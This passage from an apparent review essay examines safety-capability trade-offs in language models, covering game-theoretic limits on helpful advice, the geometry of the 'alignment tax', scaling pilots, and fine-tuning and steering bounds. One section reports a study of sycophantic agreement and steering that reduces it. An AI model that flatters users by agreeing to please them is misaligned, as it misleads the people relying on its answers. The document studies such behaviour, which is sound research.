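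The model is a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a guard can protect only one of two doors. A thief who tries an unguarded door steals goods worth 3 if it is the left door and 1 if it is the right. If the guard protects the left door with probability p, the average loss is 3(1 − p) when the thief tries the left door and p when the thief tries the right. The guard's best plan makes these losses equal, so p = 3/4. By similar reasoning, the thief's best plan is to try the left door a quarter of the time.

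Anyone can solve a game this small. In a large game, the hard part is working out which of the many options belong in the best plans. The defender's best plan reveals this for both sides, and the attacker can then find his own plan by solving linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues used this to prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always enables the defender to find her best strategy.
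- In at least one game, the attacker cannot find his best strategy even with the advice.
- The attacker can read and interpret the same advice as the defender.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can. The advice matters only if the attacker can't solve all the games alone, which depends on an unproven conjecture that some problems computers can solve efficiently are much harder to split into parallel steps. But real attackers can already solve many such games on an ordinary computer. A similar theorem covers a harder kind of game and relies on the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP.

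Under the theorem, advice counts as fully harmful if the attacker learns his best strategy, even if the defender ends up better off. For example, a guard who picks a door by tossing a coin can lose 1.5 on average to a thief who always tries the left door. If the guard follows the published plan, no thief can take more than 0.75 on average, even after reading it. But this protection requires the potential victim to use the advice, and someone who learns how to make a weapon can harm people who were never part of the conversation.

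The theorem is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't show how much safer the advice could become if it were slightly less helpful. The researchers' second model, in which the AI knows a fact that both players lack, shows that this amount varies. In one game, treasure is in one of two places, and players who choose the same place share it. Without advice, each player expects half the treasure. Telling only the defender where it is raises her expected share to three-quarters, but telling both players brings it back to a half.

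Another game has four equally likely situations, and knowing which one holds helps the defender in two and the attacker in the other two. If the AI announces the situation only when doing so helps the defender, her expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the attacker also hears the announcement. Similarly, an assistant might publish the warning signs of a scam without explaining how to run one.

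Outside zero-sum games, the AI's ability to help can hurt the defender. Suppose the AI announces that a defender is strong whenever this is true. Attackers can then infer from its silence that a defender is weak. In one of the paper's examples, this lowers the defender's expected payoff from 2 to −3.5. A binding promise never to comment would prevent the loss.

Real systems can avoid the theorem's limit by violating its third condition. A company can vet its users, or an assistant can ask follow-up questions that a real target would find easy to answer. Attackers can lie, so this works only to the extent that the AI can check the answers or make pretending difficult. A company could also give deliberately imprecise advice, which violates the first condition, but honest users would then get worse help.

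### The angle between safety and capability

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) studies small changes to a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity it uses to process text. The theory assumes that safety improves along a direction v and capability along a direction c, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. A change δ has a maximum size of B, which represents the limit on how far training may shift the model's behaviour.

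The change in each score is the length of δ along that score's direction, so dC = c·δ for capability and dS = v·δ for safety. To see how they are related, split the safety direction into a part along c and a part along u, a direction at right angles to c:

v = cos(α) × c + sin(α) × u

It follows that

dS = dC × cos(α) + sin(α) × (u·δ)

By Pythagoras, a change of size B that extends dC along c can extend at most √(B² − dC²) along u. The safety gain is therefore limited to

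dS ≤ dC × cos(α) + sin(α) × √(B² − dC²)

A change that extends exactly that far along u reaches the limit, so the formula gives the whole frontier under these assumptions. The table shows some points for B = 1.

| Change in capability | Highest safety gain at 120° | Highest safety gain at 60° |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| +0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

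At 120 degrees, the two directions partly conflict, but a developer can still raise safety by 0.87 without losing any capability, or raise both by 0.5. The largest possible safety gain, 1, lowers capability by 0.5. At 60 degrees, the largest safety gain also raises capability by 0.5. Improving both is impossible only at 180 degrees, which agrees with the gradient test. If v and c are the gradients of the two scores, an angle of 120 degrees is evidence that the model is in the interior.

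Young misreads the formula at an angle of zero, calling this case "the hard problem" and saying that any safety gain then requires an almost equal sacrifice of capability. The equal sacrifice occurs at 180 degrees. At zero degrees, the formula becomes dS ≤ dC, and a change of size 1 along the shared direction raises both scores by 1.

The confusion probably comes from Young's "tax rate", cos²(α). It equals 1 at both 0 and 180 degrees, and 0.25 at both 60 and 120, so it cannot show whether a capability helps safety or conflicts with it. The principal angle, a standard measure that the paper also uses, has the same problem because it ignores which way a direction points and never exceeds 90 degrees. The paper notes that at an angle near zero, adding the capability also activates the computation relevant to safety, which fits help better than conflict. The formula is sound if researchers keep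 the sign of the cosine.

Holding a capability fixed only rules out some of the changes a developer could have made, so it cannot make a better combination of two safety goals achievable. At most, it could make good combinations easier to find. Young therefore also overstates the case in arguing that, when two safety goals pull a capability in opposite directions, holding it fixed strictly improves the frontier between them.

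### Would a wider model pay less?

Young separates an *incidental* tax, which comes from the model's limited capacity, from an *intrinsic* one, which comes from the tasks themselves. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent unrelated concepts have to overlap a little. The average squared cosine between two random directions is 1/d in a model of width d, so this kind of overlap shrinks as models get wider. Persuasion and manipulation may overlap at any width, because both require understanding what readers believe and what will move them.

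Young therefore proposes measuring the tax across models of different widths. If the tax shrinks towards zero as the models get wider, it is incidental, and if it levels off above zero, part of it is intrinsic. The table shows two invented cases.

| Width | Incidental only (140/d) | Partly intrinsic (0.04 + 100/d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| 2,000 | 0.070 | 0.090 |
| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.065 |
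| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Both curves fall steeply at first, so someone with noisy measurements from a few small models could easily mistake one for the other. The test also needs the sign of the tax rate, because squaring removes it and the squared rate would also level off if safety and capability permanently supported each other. The intrinsic part depends on the structure of the data, so different training data might still reduce it.

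Young left the test as future work, and nobody seems to have carried it out. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, looked for studies that directly measured how the effort needed to keep a model safe changes with its size, and found none. The closest evidence includes an older experiment in which training on human feedback lowered the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but raised it at 13 and 52 billion. This result is encouraging, but it does not separate the effect of width from the effects of other differences between larger and smaller models.

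Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as model size to the power 0.48, so a model 100 times larger would need about nine times as much. The compute needed to correct false answers barely changed with size (exponent −0.05). Both exponents became less favourable at the larger sizes, and the result for sycophancy was inconclusive. The pilot measured the compute needed to make models safer, whereas Young's test concerns lost capability.

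In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) found a correlation of −0.989 between reasoning and truthfulness scores across eight Pythia models, which became +0.963 when both scores were divided by the model's width. But Amin acknowledges that this division can create a spurious positive correlation. If width grows tenfold, dividing by it will usually make both scores fall, whatever their real relationship. A separate measurement supports the idea of a bottleneck at the model's output, but these were base models with no safety training, so the results cannot show how much capability is lost to safety training.

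Other experiments cast doubt on whether angles predict behaviour. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with users to please them and when it agreed with correct facts. Most of the principal angles between the two were 65 to 89 degrees. The researchers then *steered* the model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it ran. The vector overlapped almost equally with both kinds of agreement, but at the strongest setting sycophantic agreement fell to 9% while agreement with correct facts was still 72%. From the overlap alone, one would probably have expected similar effects on both.

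A single safety direction may not exist either. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, fine-tuned models on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight changes that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Across five models, they found no set of directions specific to safety. This is compatible with the success of null-space training, which needs directions that ordinary tasks hardly use but doesn't need them to be exclusive to safety.

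### A guarantee is not a limit

Despite its title, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* does not prove that developers must lose anything. In that paper, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed what happens when a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a new task. In one version, the training also includes safety examples, which count with weight λ. The capability gap, or how much worse the model fits the task than an ideal model would, then satisfies

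gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × K(x)

The sum runs over prompts that appear in both the safety examples and the task data. D(x) is the share of safety examples with prompt x, and K(x) measures how much the desired safe answers to x differ from the desired task answers. If λ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety examples use shared prompts, and K(x) is 2 for each shared prompt, the gap is at most 0.1.

This is an upper limit on the *loss*, so it guarantees that the developer will lose no more than that amount. An outer bound would show a minimum loss that the developer can't avoid. If the two datasets share no prompts, or have the same target answers for every prompt they share, the upper limit is zero. The theory then allows a model to be almost ideal at both safety and capability, given a heavy enough weight on the right safety examples. The paper's other three theorems are also guarantees.

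The proof compares the trained model with one that gives ideal task answers to task prompts and ideal safe answers to all other prompts. It therefore assumes that a single model can do both, which rules out conflicts due to limited capacity. It also assumes that training finds the best solution, which real training may not do. Fine-tuning on one prompt can also change the answers to similar prompts, but the theorem treats prompts as unrelated.

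Chen and colleagues tested the theory on Llama-2-7B. Fine-tuning on computer code, which had little in common with the safety data, led to the smallest capability gap. But the "safety" data was Orca, a set of general instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between fitting two datasets, which is only indirect evidence about safety.

In the other version, the developer uses no safety examples but keeps the weights within a distance ε of the original model. If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can rise by at most L × ε. The matching theorem for capability needs a correction, because it states the same kind of improvement however small ε is, and a model whose weights cannot change cannot improve. The proof works only if ε is large enough to allow the weight update it uses.

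Chen and colleagues cite SafeLoRA as an example of this approach. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less capable. When it was applied to a Qwen model fine-tuned on science questions, both safety and accuracy fell.

### How far a limit reaches

Young's formula is *local*, meaning it describes only models close to the starting point, because larger changes can alter the directions themselves. It also describes average behaviour, and Young expects protection against deliberate attacks to reduce capability more.

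Batra, Karuturi and colleagues give another local result in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. They calculate the loss of alignment from a change δ in a model's weights as ½δᵀFδ, where F measures how sensitive the aligned model's behaviour is to each weight. For example, suppose F is 4 for one weight and 0 for another, with no interaction between them. Moving the first weight by 0.1 then adds 0.02 to the loss, and moving the second adds nothing. The formula is exact only under an approximation that ignores terms important for larger changes, although they call it exact.

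A result can also cover large changes but only one method. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived an upper limit on how often a steered model answers correctly. In a simplified form, it is

P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × (1 + kr²))

where P₀ is the chance of a correct answer without steering, r is the strength of steering, and k depends on the model and the question. If P₀ is 0.9 and k is 1, the limit is 0.818 at r = 1 and 0.899 at r = 0.1. For moderate steering, the guaranteed gain in alignment is roughly proportional to r, so a tenth of the steering can bring about a tenth of the gain for about a ninetieth of the loss. The limit holds with high probability if steering affects unrelated answers like random noise. It doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which may reach models that steering cannot.

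As with the gradient test, a local conflict does not show that a trade-off is genuine, because a better model such as F may lie farther away. The limit from identically worded requests would also apply to F, because it depends on the information a model receives, not on its weights. A model would need more information about who is asking to get past that limit.
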